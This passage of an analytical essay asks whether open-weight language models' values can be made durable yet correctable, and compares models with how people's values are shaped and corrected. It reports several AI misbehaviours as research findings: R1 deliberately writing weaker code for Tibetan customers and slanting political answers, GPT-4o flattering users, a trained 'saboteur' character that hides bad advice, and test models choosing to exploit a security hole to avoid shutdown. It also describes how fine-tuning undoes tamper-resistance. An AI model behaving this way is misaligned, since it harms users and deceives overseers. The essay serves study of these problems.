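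Values are much more like the second kind. R1 needs only the ability to write code, and a tendency to use it less well for some people than for others, to write worse code for a customer in Tibet. DeepSeek could not have prevented this by deleting documents about programming or Tibet from its training data, since the model would then have been worse at programming and at answering questions about Tibet.

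In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with refusals. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so a test at that point would have shown little difference between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and tested them again.

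The model pretrained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%, probably because it had never learned to recognise what it should refuse. So removing bad examples made the tendency to refuse less durable, the opposite of what happened with biology.

### Adding good examples

Maini and colleagues had more success when they added text. Rewriting mildly harmful documents so that they explained the dangers brought the rate down to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request brought it to 25.1%, and articles on why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%.

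The best result, 8.4%, also relied on a warning tag that the researchers had inserted into harmful passages during pretraining. During generation, a search procedure can drop the continuations most likely to lead to that tag. Users who run the weights with ordinary software would lose any part of the gain that depends on this procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from this project and found that the filtered ones didn't consistently resist deliberate retraining better than unfiltered ones. The durability that Maini and colleagues found is therefore best understood as protection against accidental changes rather than deliberate retraining.

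Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to studying values in the full sense. They wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered two actions, such as reporting a security hole or using it to avoid being shut down. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model. One learned from ordinary web text and one from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text mixed with about 1% invented documents, such as news articles and stories. AI systems behaved well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

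Before any post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time on the questions that the invented documents covered. Filtering lowered this to 31%, the good examples lowered it to 9%, and the bad examples raised it to 51%. The good examples also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions that the documents didn't cover, so teaching to the test can't explain the whole improvement. The bad examples had no effect on those questions.

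All four models then went through the same post-training on more than 2 million conversations. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. Finally, Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates stayed roughly the same.

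According to Ji and colleagues' theory, further training should have pulled the models back towards their pretraining behaviour. Tice and colleagues saw no sign of this, though their extra training was on unrelated subjects and didn't push against the values. When they instead trained the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or sport, all four began to behave badly on other subjects. The good examples gave no consistent protection against this.

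The models were small and were tested on two-choice questions, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a value from pretraining can survive the kind of fine-tuning an ordinary company does. The ordinary model also kept its higher rate of bad choices through the 728 million tokens, just as the better model kept its lower one.

### Training a character

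Post-training can also set values, and it's much cheaper than pretraining. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) started from three published models of 4 to 8 billion weights. For each character they wanted, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing traits such as a readiness to tease people gently. A larger model answered questions in that character, and the smaller model learned to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and learned from those too.

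They made 11 characters this way, including one that was loving, one that put human flourishing first, one that flattered users, and a saboteur that hid bad advice behind a helpful manner.

To test how deep the change went, the researchers told each model in eight different ways to stop acting and be itself, then used a classifier to identify which character was speaking. On average, the trained characters held up better than those produced by a system prompt or steering. In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third. For models trained without the reflections and conversations, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

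These tests changed only the prompt, not the weights. None of the paper's main experiments fine-tuned a model after its character training, so they don't show whether the character would survive fine-tuning. One result suggests that it might not, at least if someone set out to replace it. Before character training, the three models ranked about 150 traits quite differently, with an average correlation of 0.44 between their rankings. After each had learned the loving character, the correlation was 0.87. A modest round of training with adapters had largely overwritten the differences between the manners their developers had given them.

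Resistance to prompts protects a published model's bad values as well as its good ones. Changing the prompt was the quickest fix for GPT-4o's flattery, and it worked on nearly all of R1's political answers. If a model flatters users because of its character training, and that character resists instructions to drop it, ordinary users lose the only fix that doesn't require training the model.

### Training against later changes

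The third approach makes durability itself a goal of training. Tamirisa and colleagues published an influential version in 2024, known as TAR. Let $v(\theta)$ again be a score for the tendency that the developer wants to keep, and let $F(\theta)$ be the weights after a simulated round of further training. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights that minimise

$$L_{\text{skill}}(\theta) - \alpha\, v(\theta) - \beta\, v(F(\theta))$$

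The first term keeps the model useful, the second rewards the tendency in the current model, and the third rewards it after someone else has trained the model further. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the terms' relative weights. The method takes a lot of compute because the developer has to repeatedly simulate short fine-tuning runs during training.

Later in 2024, a group led by Xiangyu Qi tested such safeguards more broadly and concluded that developers can easily overstate their durability. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both this study and one from 2025 found that TAR did not hold up well under further training and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate.

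The simulation $F$ covers only the kinds of further training that the developer thought of, and people who download the model may train it in other ways. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reported that further training consistently undid the existing techniques within several hundred steps, often fewer. This is largely why they turned to the pretraining text.

### The durability dilemma

If these methods improve until a developer can make any tendency last, they will work for bad tendencies too, because nothing in them depends on whether the tendency is good. In the formula above, $v$ could measure honesty or loyalty to a party line, and the calculation would be the same. Maiya and colleagues used the same recipe for both the loving character and the saboteur.

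1. A developer can publish a model with a value error that it hasn't noticed, or that it doesn't regard as an error.
2. Other people correct such an error in the weights by training the model further.
3. A durable tendency is one that further training doesn't easily remove.
4. So if the error is among the tendencies that the developer has made durable, the people who hold copies will find it hard to correct.

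The first step is well supported, since R1's weak code took about eight months to surface. The second describes what Perplexity did. The fourth depends heavily on its condition, because a method that protects one tendency needn't protect all the others. If a developer made R1's refusal to help with weapons durable, the flaws in its code for Tibetan customers would in principle be as easy to correct as before. An unnoticed error is a problem mainly when it is part of the protected tendency or is protected along with it. For example, a developer who protected "caution on sensitive subjects" might also protect R1's refusal to write code for Falun Gong.

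Pretraining is less selective. Tice and colleagues tried to shape one broad tendency, but the rest of the web text shaped the model too, and any faults it left were present from the start. Their results also complicate the claim that good and bad values last equally well. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining was better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. But when the bad examples came only near the end of pretraining, the harm outlasted post-training.

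Durability makes a model harder to change but doesn't make change impossible, so it probably deters a charity that finds its assistant slightly unfair to some clients sooner than it deters a determined misuser. The expense of changing a model also varies by subject. O'Brien and colleagues cite over $200,000 for building the biology data sets and tests they used, whereas Tice and colleagues generated about a billion tokens of documents about AI conduct for roughly $500. Material for changing a value is cheap, at least for a small model, which helps both people who want to repair a model and people who want to spoil it.

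### Durable prohibitions and adjustable values

One response is to make only a few prohibitions durable and leave everything else open to change. Let $p$ be the probability that the protected tendency is an error. Let $G$ be the harm that durability prevents if the tendency is right, and $B$ the harm it causes, by blocking repairs, if the tendency is wrong. Durability is worth having if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,B, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{G}{G+B}$$

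For a ban on help with biological weapons, $G$ is enormous and $B$ is small, perhaps some worse answers for biologists. If $G$ is 100 times $B$, making the ban durable is worthwhile even when the developer is very unsure of the details. For a stance on a political dispute, $G$ is small because few people would bother to remove a fair answer, and $B$ is larger because a slanted answer could mislead millions. If $B$ is four times $G$, the developer should be more than 80% sure of the stance before making it durable.

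This arrangement already exists in part. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* lack one field of knowledge, and people can still fine-tune them for other purposes. Several large developers also say they filter pretraining data, though O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details. A durable ban on conduct such as deceiving a user is still only a goal, because the evidence for durability is much weaker for tendencies than for knowledge.

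The developer also decides what goes on the list. DeepSeek might well have counted Taiwan's status among its prohibitions. Its own estimate of $p$ would have been close to zero, so the formula would have supported going ahead.

### Keys and expiry dates

A key would let approved people modify a model and prevent everyone else from doing so. Hosted models have this in effect, because the owner decides who may fine-tune them. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for knowledge, in which a hosted model isn't taught about a dangerous field but can consult a database on it for trusted users.

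For open weights, a key seems to be only an idea. Anyone who has the file can change it, so any lock would have to be trained into the model. That would make it another form of tamper resistance, which has a record of failure. The developer could instead encrypt the weights and let them run only on special hardware, but then people couldn't freely modify the model, and it would no longer be open-weight. A key would also give the developer control over repairs again. For example, Perplexity would have needed DeepSeek's permission to remove a slant that DeepSeek presumably wanted.

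An expiry date has a different purpose. It wouldn't make an error easier to correct, but it would limit how long people go on using the faulty model. In the earlier example, with 1 million requests a day and a half-life of 180 days, the faulty open model received about 260 million requests after discovery. Suppose every copy stopped working a year after release, and someone found the error after 240 days. The remaining 125 days of use would add up to

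$$\frac{U h}{\ln 2}\left(1 - 2^{-125/180}\right) \approx 99\text{ million}$$

requests, a reduction of about 60%.

That figure holds only if every copy expires on schedule, and there is no obvious way to ensure this. Weights contain no clock, so the model learns the date only from its input, which the user controls. A user can also delete a date check in the surrounding software. Training a model to stop answering after a certain date would create another tendency that later training could remove. A licence could set an end date, but it would be as hard to enforce as a duty to update. Like keys, expiry for open-weight models appears to be only a proposal.

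### Publishing an earlier copy

A developer can also publish a copy of the model saved before the last phases of training, so that other people can add different values. This is possible now, and experiments on pretraining suggest it could work. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from invented documents about well-behaved AI. After the usual post-training, it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining.

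Repairing a published model in this way would also mean repeating its post-training, which for a model of R1's size would cost far more than Perplexity's 40,000 examples did. An earlier copy would also give people with bad purposes a starting point without the developer's safeguards. A developer that publishes one keeps its model easy to correct but gives up much of the protection that durable values would have offered.

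## How much do people depend on lifelong social correction?

A developer that makes a model's values durable gives up some chance of correcting them, whereas people's values seem to be both durable and correctable. Most adults hold much the same values for decades, while their friends, relatives, employers and courts continue to approve, complain and punish. It is hard to tell how much of that stability comes from what people learned when young and how much from those responses.

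### Values built by reward

In 2022 two AI safety researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, published a series of essays on shard theory, their account of how values form in the human brain. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, human values are shards, or influences on decision-making that become active in particular contexts.

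In the summary's example, seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain reinforces the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts become more likely in similar situations. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which strongly affects their behaviour at a dinner party but hardly affects how they fill in a tax return.

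A textbook formula from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, shows what this implies when the smiles stop. Let $\theta$ be the strengths of the learner's connections, $c$ the context, $a$ what the learner did, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ the probability of doing it. If $r$ is the reward that followed and $b$ the reward the learner expected, then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c)$$

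When the reward $r$ is higher than the expected reward $b$, the act becomes more likely in that context, and when it is lower, the act becomes less likely. If friends smile at a joke as expected, $r - b$ is zero and the tendency to joke with them doesn't change. If they stop smiling, $r$ falls below $b$ and the tendency weakens. But someone who takes a job in a lighthouse and sees no friends has nothing to learn from, so the tendency stays roughly the same. If people learn this way, a value should weaken faster when others respond with indifference than when they are absent.

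Pope and Turner study people because they hope to learn about AI. AXRP (2023), a podcast that interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. The comparison rests on the assumption that most circuits in the brain start out roughly random, as a network's weights do, and take shape under a crude inborn reward system. If that is right, people are examples of learners that start with simple rewards and come to care about friends, honesty and many other things the rewards did not specify.

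Shard theory has trouble explaining people who change all at once. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) argues that the theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning well but neglects "top-down" influences, which may make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, a person who reads about factory farming may stop eating meat at home, at work and at her mother's house in the same week, before anyone has rewarded her for it. So some correction works through argument, which needs little repetition.

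### An inborn reward for approval

Shard theory allows any reward to build a value and doesn't specify how much of the reward comes from other people. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks much of it does. He considers shard theory one of several unsatisfying explanations of why people mostly don't pursue their goals ruthlessly. His *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) proposes a different explanation, which he calls Approval Reward.

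Byrnes proposes that the human brain has an inborn reward for other people's good feelings towards oneself. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels good if the other person seems pleased and bad if she seems displeased. The reward then generalises to situations in which she is absent and one only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day in most people. In his example, someone who saves for three months to buy a car feels the pleasure of pride at once, and probably tells friends how the plan is going or imagines telling them.

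On this account, people also want to have the values that their friends and idols would admire. Byrnes uses this to explain why people accept changes in their own values so calmly. A planner that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal, because it would cure less cancer without it. A person whose friends admire open-mindedness has much less reason to resist a change in values. People's values also influence whom they admire, and so whose approval they keep seeking, which mildly counteracts this openness to change.

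Approval Reward supports the case for dependence, since the reward comes from others and acts throughout life. But it would also let people do without others for a while, because an imagined friend can reward them too. The degree of dependence hinges on how long this effect lasts without contact with the real friend, which Byrnes doesn't estimate. The brain mechanism he proposes is also a hypothesis, involving cell groups that nobody has yet identified. He estimates that roughly 99% of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, with sociopaths and similar people making up the rest, but this is a rough impression, not a survey result.

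Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich reached a similar view from the study of culture. They argued in 2011 that people evolved a "norm psychology", a readiness to work out the local rules, follow them, and expect others to punish anyone who doesn't. This would explain why people in one place feel strongly about head coverings and people elsewhere about queueing. Approval can keep people punishing offenders, since scolding a liar shows their friends that they value honesty. But approval can't easily explain how scolding began, because nobody would have seen it as a sign of honesty until honest people already tended to scold liars. People probably first got angry at those who harmed them, and onlookers then learned to treat anger at an offence as evidence of caring about the rule.

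### Cooperation with and without punishment

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter measured what happens to cooperation when people have no way to punish each other. In the experiment that Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, reported, students played for real money in groups of four. In each round a player received 20 units, and could keep them or put some into a common project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, whoever had contributed it. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$, the player's earnings are

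$$\pi_i = 20 - g_i + 0.4 \sum_{j=1}^{4} g_j$$

Each contributed unit earns the group 1.6 units but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute fully and 20 if none contributes anything. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the others earn 24 each.

In half of the rounds, players then saw what the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. Each point cost the punisher 1 unit and the punished player 3, so the rest of the group had to spend 4 units between them to cancel the 12 units a free rider gained over cooperating. Groups changed every round so that no two players met twice, which meant that punishers paid to improve how someone would treat other players in later rounds.

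Even so, more than four in five players punished someone at least once. About three-quarters of players contributed 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while over three-quarters contributed 15 or more in the last round with it. Earlier experiments by Fehr and Gächter (1999), described in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave similar results. The further free riders fell below the group's standard, the more heavily others punished them.

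Without punishment, players in these experiments began by contributing slightly more than half of their money, so they arrived with some willingness to share. Contributions collapsed within a few rounds, probably because many people contribute as long as others do and stop when they see someone taking advantage. If so, the players lost trust in strangers but were still willing to share with people who would do the same.

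Money may also matter less than the experiments suggest. David Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players in a similar game send each other points that expressed disapproval but had no monetary cost for anyone. At first this raised contributions about as much as fines did, though fines worked better in the long run. Disapproval from anonymous strangers was enough to change behaviour for a while, as Byrnes would expect.

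### Adults who barely change

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly give the best evidence on the other side. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) analysed 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed panels of Americans three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014.

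People often give different answers in different years, so Kiley and Vaisey had to tell lasting change from noise. Call one person's three answers $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. If the person has a settled view $u$ and each answer is that view plus a passing disturbance, then

$$y_t = u + e_t$$

and the first two answers predict the third equally well. If the person's view really moves and stays moved, then

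$$y_t = y_{t-1} + e_t$$

and the second answer already contains everything useful in the first. Most questions fitted the settled pattern better. Lasting change did occur, more often among younger people and more often on public behaviour and prominent issues than on private attitudes.

Studies of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values, such as benevolence, security and achievement, had similar results, with an exception. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values suited their new surroundings early in the transition, probably because they had chosen surroundings that matched their values. Values changed to fit the new setting most clearly among the migrants, whose lives had changed most.

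People also follow some norms when nobody can catch them. In one type of experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more money for higher numbers. Johannes Abeler and colleagues (2019) combined 90 such studies and found that participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Strangers stop sharing within a few rounds but stay mostly honest here, perhaps because a liar can't blame the other players. Participants may also imagine what the experimenter would think, in which case Approval Reward still affects them without an observer.

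### Inherited differences

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, disputes that experience builds most values. His *The heritability of human values* (2022) calls shard theory a relatively "blank slate" view and contrasts it with about 150 years of research on inheritance. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits. On average, genetic differences accounted for 49% of the variation, while the family environment that siblings share typically accounted for very little. The genetic share is about 40% for political values. For some traits, notably intelligence, the genetic share grows between infancy and adulthood, when one might expect experience to matter increasingly.

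His objection bears on social correction as much as on shard theory. If upbringing and friends did most of the work, children who grew up in the same home should resemble each other whatever their genes. The simplest method of estimating the genetic share compares the correlation between identical twins, $r_{MZ}$, with that between fraternal twins, $r_{DZ}$, who share about half as much of their varying DNA:

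$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{MZ} - r_{DZ})$$

With invented correlations of 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, $h^2$ is 0.40. The shared home accounts for $2r_{DZ} - r_{MZ}$, or 0.05. The remaining 0.55 covers whatever differs between identical twins, including their separate friends, spouses and employers, as well as measurement error. Even these figures leave room for correction by people outside the family.

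Turner replied that inborn reward systems can differ between people and change with age without contradicting the theory. Another commenter on Miller's essay gave puberty as an example of the reward system changing through development rather than learning. Approval Reward is itself an inborn drive, and people with a strongly heritable wish for approval could learn opposite lessons from it in two towns. People with different dispositions also seek out different company and provoke different responses, and twin studies count the results as genetic. Fuentes and Bird (2022) go further and argue that heritability is a correlation and does not measure how much nature contributes relative to nurture.

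The figures also leave out any influence that everyone shares. If every employer in a country dismisses staff who steal, the rule adds nothing to the differences between twins, so a twin study would not detect its effect even if theft would triple without it. Panel surveys have a similar limitation, since most respondents spend the years between interviews in the same society and largely among the same people. Respondents would give the same answers whether their views were settled or depended on constant reinforcement from others. Polish migrants in Britain are informative because their surroundings changed and their values changed to some degree as well.

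### Correcting conduct and correcting values

Removing a sanction can show whether it changed someone's values or only their conduct. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, the threat of punishment raised contributions at once, before anyone had been fined, and contributions fell when players who had started with punishment went on without it. A person's values can hardly change within a minute and change back an hour later. The experiments therefore show that conduct depends strongly on the threat of punishment, at least among strangers with money at stake, but they provide little evidence about values.

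The evidence suggests that people's values depend only partly on lifelong social correction. Adults' values rarely change much while their surroundings stay the same, and change somewhat when their surroundings change a lot. But other people have to live with a person's conduct, and someone whose values are only fairly good may behave decently only if others keep complaining when they don't. Byrnes argues that laws and checks can't keep a society honest unless most people want to follow and enforce its norms, and that a good constitution doesn't by itself repair a corrupt country. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes today's AI systems as unconstrained by such norms and institutions.

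### Replacing a generation

A society can improve without correcting anyone, because the old die and the young grow up with different views. Let $s$ be the share of adults who are replaced each year, $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{old}}$ the average support for some view among those arriving and those leaving, and $d$ the average yearly change among everyone who stays. Average support then changes by

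$$\Delta \bar{v} = s\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}) + (1 - s)\,d$$

If 2% of adults are replaced each year, and 80% of the newcomers hold the view compared with 30% of those leaving, support rises by one percentage point a year when $d$ is zero.

Some changes in public opinion are too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages in 1996, and 71% in 2023, a rise of about 1.6 points a year. If 2% of the adult population turns over each year, replacement alone would require support to be about 80 points higher among people entering that population than among those leaving it. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds, which fits Kiley and Vaisey's exception for prominent issues. Replacement probably explains more of the change on issues that get less attention.

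The best measurement of replacement comes from science. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figures lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. Other researchers published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

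The outsiders had apparently held back while the leader was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leaders had blocked rivals through control over grants or journals, and they think the prospect of challenging a dominant figure was enough to deter people. If so, leaders missed criticism that might have corrected them. But the study measures the direction and vitality of research, and doesn't show that the leaders were wrong or would have refused to change.

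### Where correction fails

Power weakens correction in everyday life as well. If Byrnes is right, powerful people enjoy approval like anyone else but have more freedom to choose who gives it, and their subordinates especially want to please someone important. Both sides then find flattery most rewarding, so powerful people may get responses to everything they do but rarely useful ones.

Isolation can be partly voluntary. Someone whose friends dislike what she does can see less of them and find others who approve. She can also change whose approval she imagines. One reader of Byrnes's essay described replacing the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character of his own choosing. He began to feel proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and he called the result a mess. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a person could keep feeling approval without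 anyone else being involved.

Social correction also enforces bad norms. Byrnes expects that up to about 99% of people could proudly adopt a norm and punish the rest "no matter what the norm is". In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported that when they ran the public-goods game in 16 cities, players in some cities punished generous contributors as well as free riders. In those cities, punishment did little or nothing to increase cooperation.

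Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg who were old enough to have formed their values before the Nazis took power. At Józefów in Poland in July 1942, their commander ordered them to shoot the village's Jews and offered to excuse the older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot eventually avoided it. He gives much weight to conformity in explaining why the rest took part, since a man who refused left the killing to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen argued in 1996 that the men acted on a hatred of Jews that had been common in Germany long before. On Browning's account, group pressure overcame the men's decent values, whereas Goldhagen's implies that their values were already bad and nobody around them wanted to correct them.

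## Where does the comparison between a person and a published model hold?

If Browning is right, most of the men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 would have behaved better in different company. A downloaded model doesn't face that pressure, because its weights stay the same whether its users approve of cruelty or all complain about its behavior. A comparison between a person and a published model has to count both the protection from bad influence and the loss of correction.

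### Change, and who can bring it about

Adults' values do change, though slowly, and correction is only one of the causes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, list many others, including age, hunger, scarcity and a person's own past choices, since people often like an option more after picking it. Some of the change is just inconsistency. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that participants changed their answer to a moral scenario 6 to 20% of the time when they saw it again.

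A published model doesn't change. Its answers vary at random, but the probabilities behind them will be the same in ten years. Values can differ between versions, however. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive versions in three families of models and found that their values clustered more tightly in later versions, most clearly between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-5. Training a base model to follow instructions also tightened the cluster and moved its centre. A family of models therefore develops a little as a person does, except that the earlier stages stay available. Anyone with a saved copy of R1, for example, can still run it as it was in January 2025.

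The comparison fails for a single file, because its weights stay fixed while a person can change. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, since most adults change little while their surroundings stay the same. Some of the changes a person can undergo are also for the worse. Someone who spends ten years among people who praise violence may come to agree with them, but if a user talks a model into praising violence, the next user still starts from the original weights.

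A bigger difference is that people harmed by a person's fault can do much of the correcting themselves, while those harmed by a model's fault depend on someone with the equipment to retrain it. Suppose a programmer writes careless code for his Tibetan clients. Once they notice, they can complain to him, to his manager or perhaps to a court. A client who gets the same treatment from R1 can complain only to whoever runs the copy, and that operator needs data and machines for a repair like Perplexity's. A model is easier to correct in one respect, because nobody needs its agreement to retrain it, whereas a programmer can ignore his critics for decades.

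### How far a correction reaches and how long the fault lasts

A manager who persuades one programmer to treat Tibetan clients fairly has to start again with the next one, whereas a corrected model file can be copied to any number of users. But the correction reaches only the users who switch to the new file, and everyone who had already downloaded the original got the error by default. Identical copies also make a fault easier to study. CrowdStrike's results from testing one copy of R1 apply to every copy, while a test of one prejudiced programmer would reveal little about his colleagues.

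A model file can outlive any person if somebody keeps it on a working disk, but most of its use ends much sooner. If use kept halving every year, about 0.1% of it would remain after ten years, while someone who forms a prejudice at 30 may act on it until he retires. Societies rely partly on retirement and death to remove old views. Abandonment removes old models from use faster, but it may never remove them completely, since someone can always pick up an old file and build on it.

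### Response to disapproval

People react to disapproval even when nobody tells them what they did wrong. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do the same. They had Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, join two OpenAI models in debating difficult exam questions. The OpenAI models followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". They answered "No response" whenever Gemma broke the rule and otherwise shared their reasoning, which improved its score.

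The newcomer could learn from a record of its last ten debates, but it mostly failed to follow the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, didn't solve the problem. The researchers then added a component that worked out the pattern from other members' messages and edited the newcomer's text to match. Compliance rose substantially, but the newcomer also copied individual members' quirks that nobody enforced. When the researchers capped answers at 200 words and gave members quirks that took many words, such as opening with a sonnet, accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half for the model that had performed best in this component. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier studies found that they do so less when copying has a downside for them.

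Silence is probably the hardest kind of disapproval to interpret, and Wynn and colleagues didn't test human players on the same task. A user who plainly tells R1 that its answer on Taiwan repeats a government's line may well get a better one. Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, thinks language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they learned to imitate people. He doesn't claim to know whether this behaviour would last in more powerful systems.

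Even if a rebuke affects a model deeply, the effect ends with the conversation. Approval can change the weights only when somebody trains on it, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of GPT-4o. The comparison with a person therefore holds weakly within a single conversation, but not for the published weights.

### Genomes, books and legal codes

Many of these mismatches arise because a program loads the published file and uses it to run thousands of separate conversations, and other people make new files from it. It may be fairer to compare a person with each running copy or derivative, and to compare the file with something else.

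One possible comparison for a published model is a genome. Scolding a dog doesn't alter the genes it passes on, just as correcting R1 in conversation doesn't alter its weights. The comparison also fits the family trees of models on Hugging Face, where a fault in one parent can pass to thousands of descendants. But a newborn still has years of learning ahead, whereas a published model's values are already in its weights. Mutations are also random, while people fine-tune models on purpose.

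A published model is more like a book than a person in how its errors persist. A publisher who finds a mistake in a cookery book can fix the next printing, but the old copies stay on people's shelves. Readers cope because the book has a date in it and the mistake is on a page that anyone can check. R1 writes weaker code for certain customers, but users can't look this up as they could a printed mistake, because it appears only when somebody asks for code and mentions one of those customers.

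Gillian Hadfield prefers a comparison with legal texts. Some developers train models on a written set of principles that they call a constitution. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) points out that real constitutions use general terms such as "due process" so that they can survive change, and that they work only because institutions settle what the terms mean. Weights resemble such a text, and each conversation resembles a ruling on a new case. However, no court decides how every copy of an open model should be applied. Whoever runs a copy decides that, through the system prompt or fine-tuning.

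A published model's file may be most like a legal code that another country has adopted. Belgium kept the French civil code of 1804 after French rule ended. Later amendments in Paris had no force there, but Belgians could amend their own version. Similarly, a developer loses control of the copies that users have downloaded, but those users can repair them. The comparison with a person is still needed to explain how a running copy behaves, because a value affects cases that no text mentions.

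### Values that go out of date

Old laws can become unjust without anyone having made a mistake, and a model's values can become outdated in the same way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that wide use of AI speeds this up. For example, before millions of people wrote with AI, honesty rarely required anyone to disclose whether a person had written a text. The paper claims that any fixed encoding of values will be a poor fit for situations that the AI system's own use creates. That seems too strong for general values, such as not misleading people, which can cover many new cases, but it is probably true of detailed rules.

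Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worked out how large the gap becomes for a personal assistant that keeps learning. If $V$ stands for the user's values and $M$ for the assistant's record of them, the record changes at each step by

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

where $\lambda$ is the assistant's learning rate. When the user's values move at a steady speed $v$, the gap settles at $v/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the record stays about ten steps behind. A published file corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so the gap never settles and after time $t$ is simply $vt$.

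How much this matters depends on how long people use the file. American support for same-sex marriage rose by about 1.6 percentage points a year, which is fast for a moral question. If use of a model halves every $h$ years from its release, the average request comes $h/\ln 2$ years after release. With a half-life of one year, the average gap is

$$\frac{v h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.6 \times 1.44 \approx 2.3\text{ points}$$

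That is small compared with a fault like R1's slant. The calculation leaves out both the time between training and release and the derivatives that keep an old model's values in use longer. It also wouldn't apply to norms that change within months, such as Hadfield's example of mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. Kanwal and Tran similarly describe abstract values such as security and benevolence as relatively persistent, and everyday wants as quick to change. A model trained closely on what people like this year should therefore go out of date fastest.

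Tomašev and colleagues also consider how a stale assistant affects its user. In their formula, the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind a changing society by $1 + \alpha/\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's influence. Their default settings double the lag. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the lag becomes enormous, although real users would presumably stop listening long before that. They also count being out of step with society as a loss, but concede that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary.

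Keeping an old version of a model can even help, as it did for anyone who kept the January version of R1 and so avoided the stricter slant of R1-0528. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that models built to predict people's moral choices became less accurate over time, but it distinguishes legitimate changes of mind from those due to inattention or bias. A saved model file doesn't reflect either kind of change.

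### Values that outlast the people who set them

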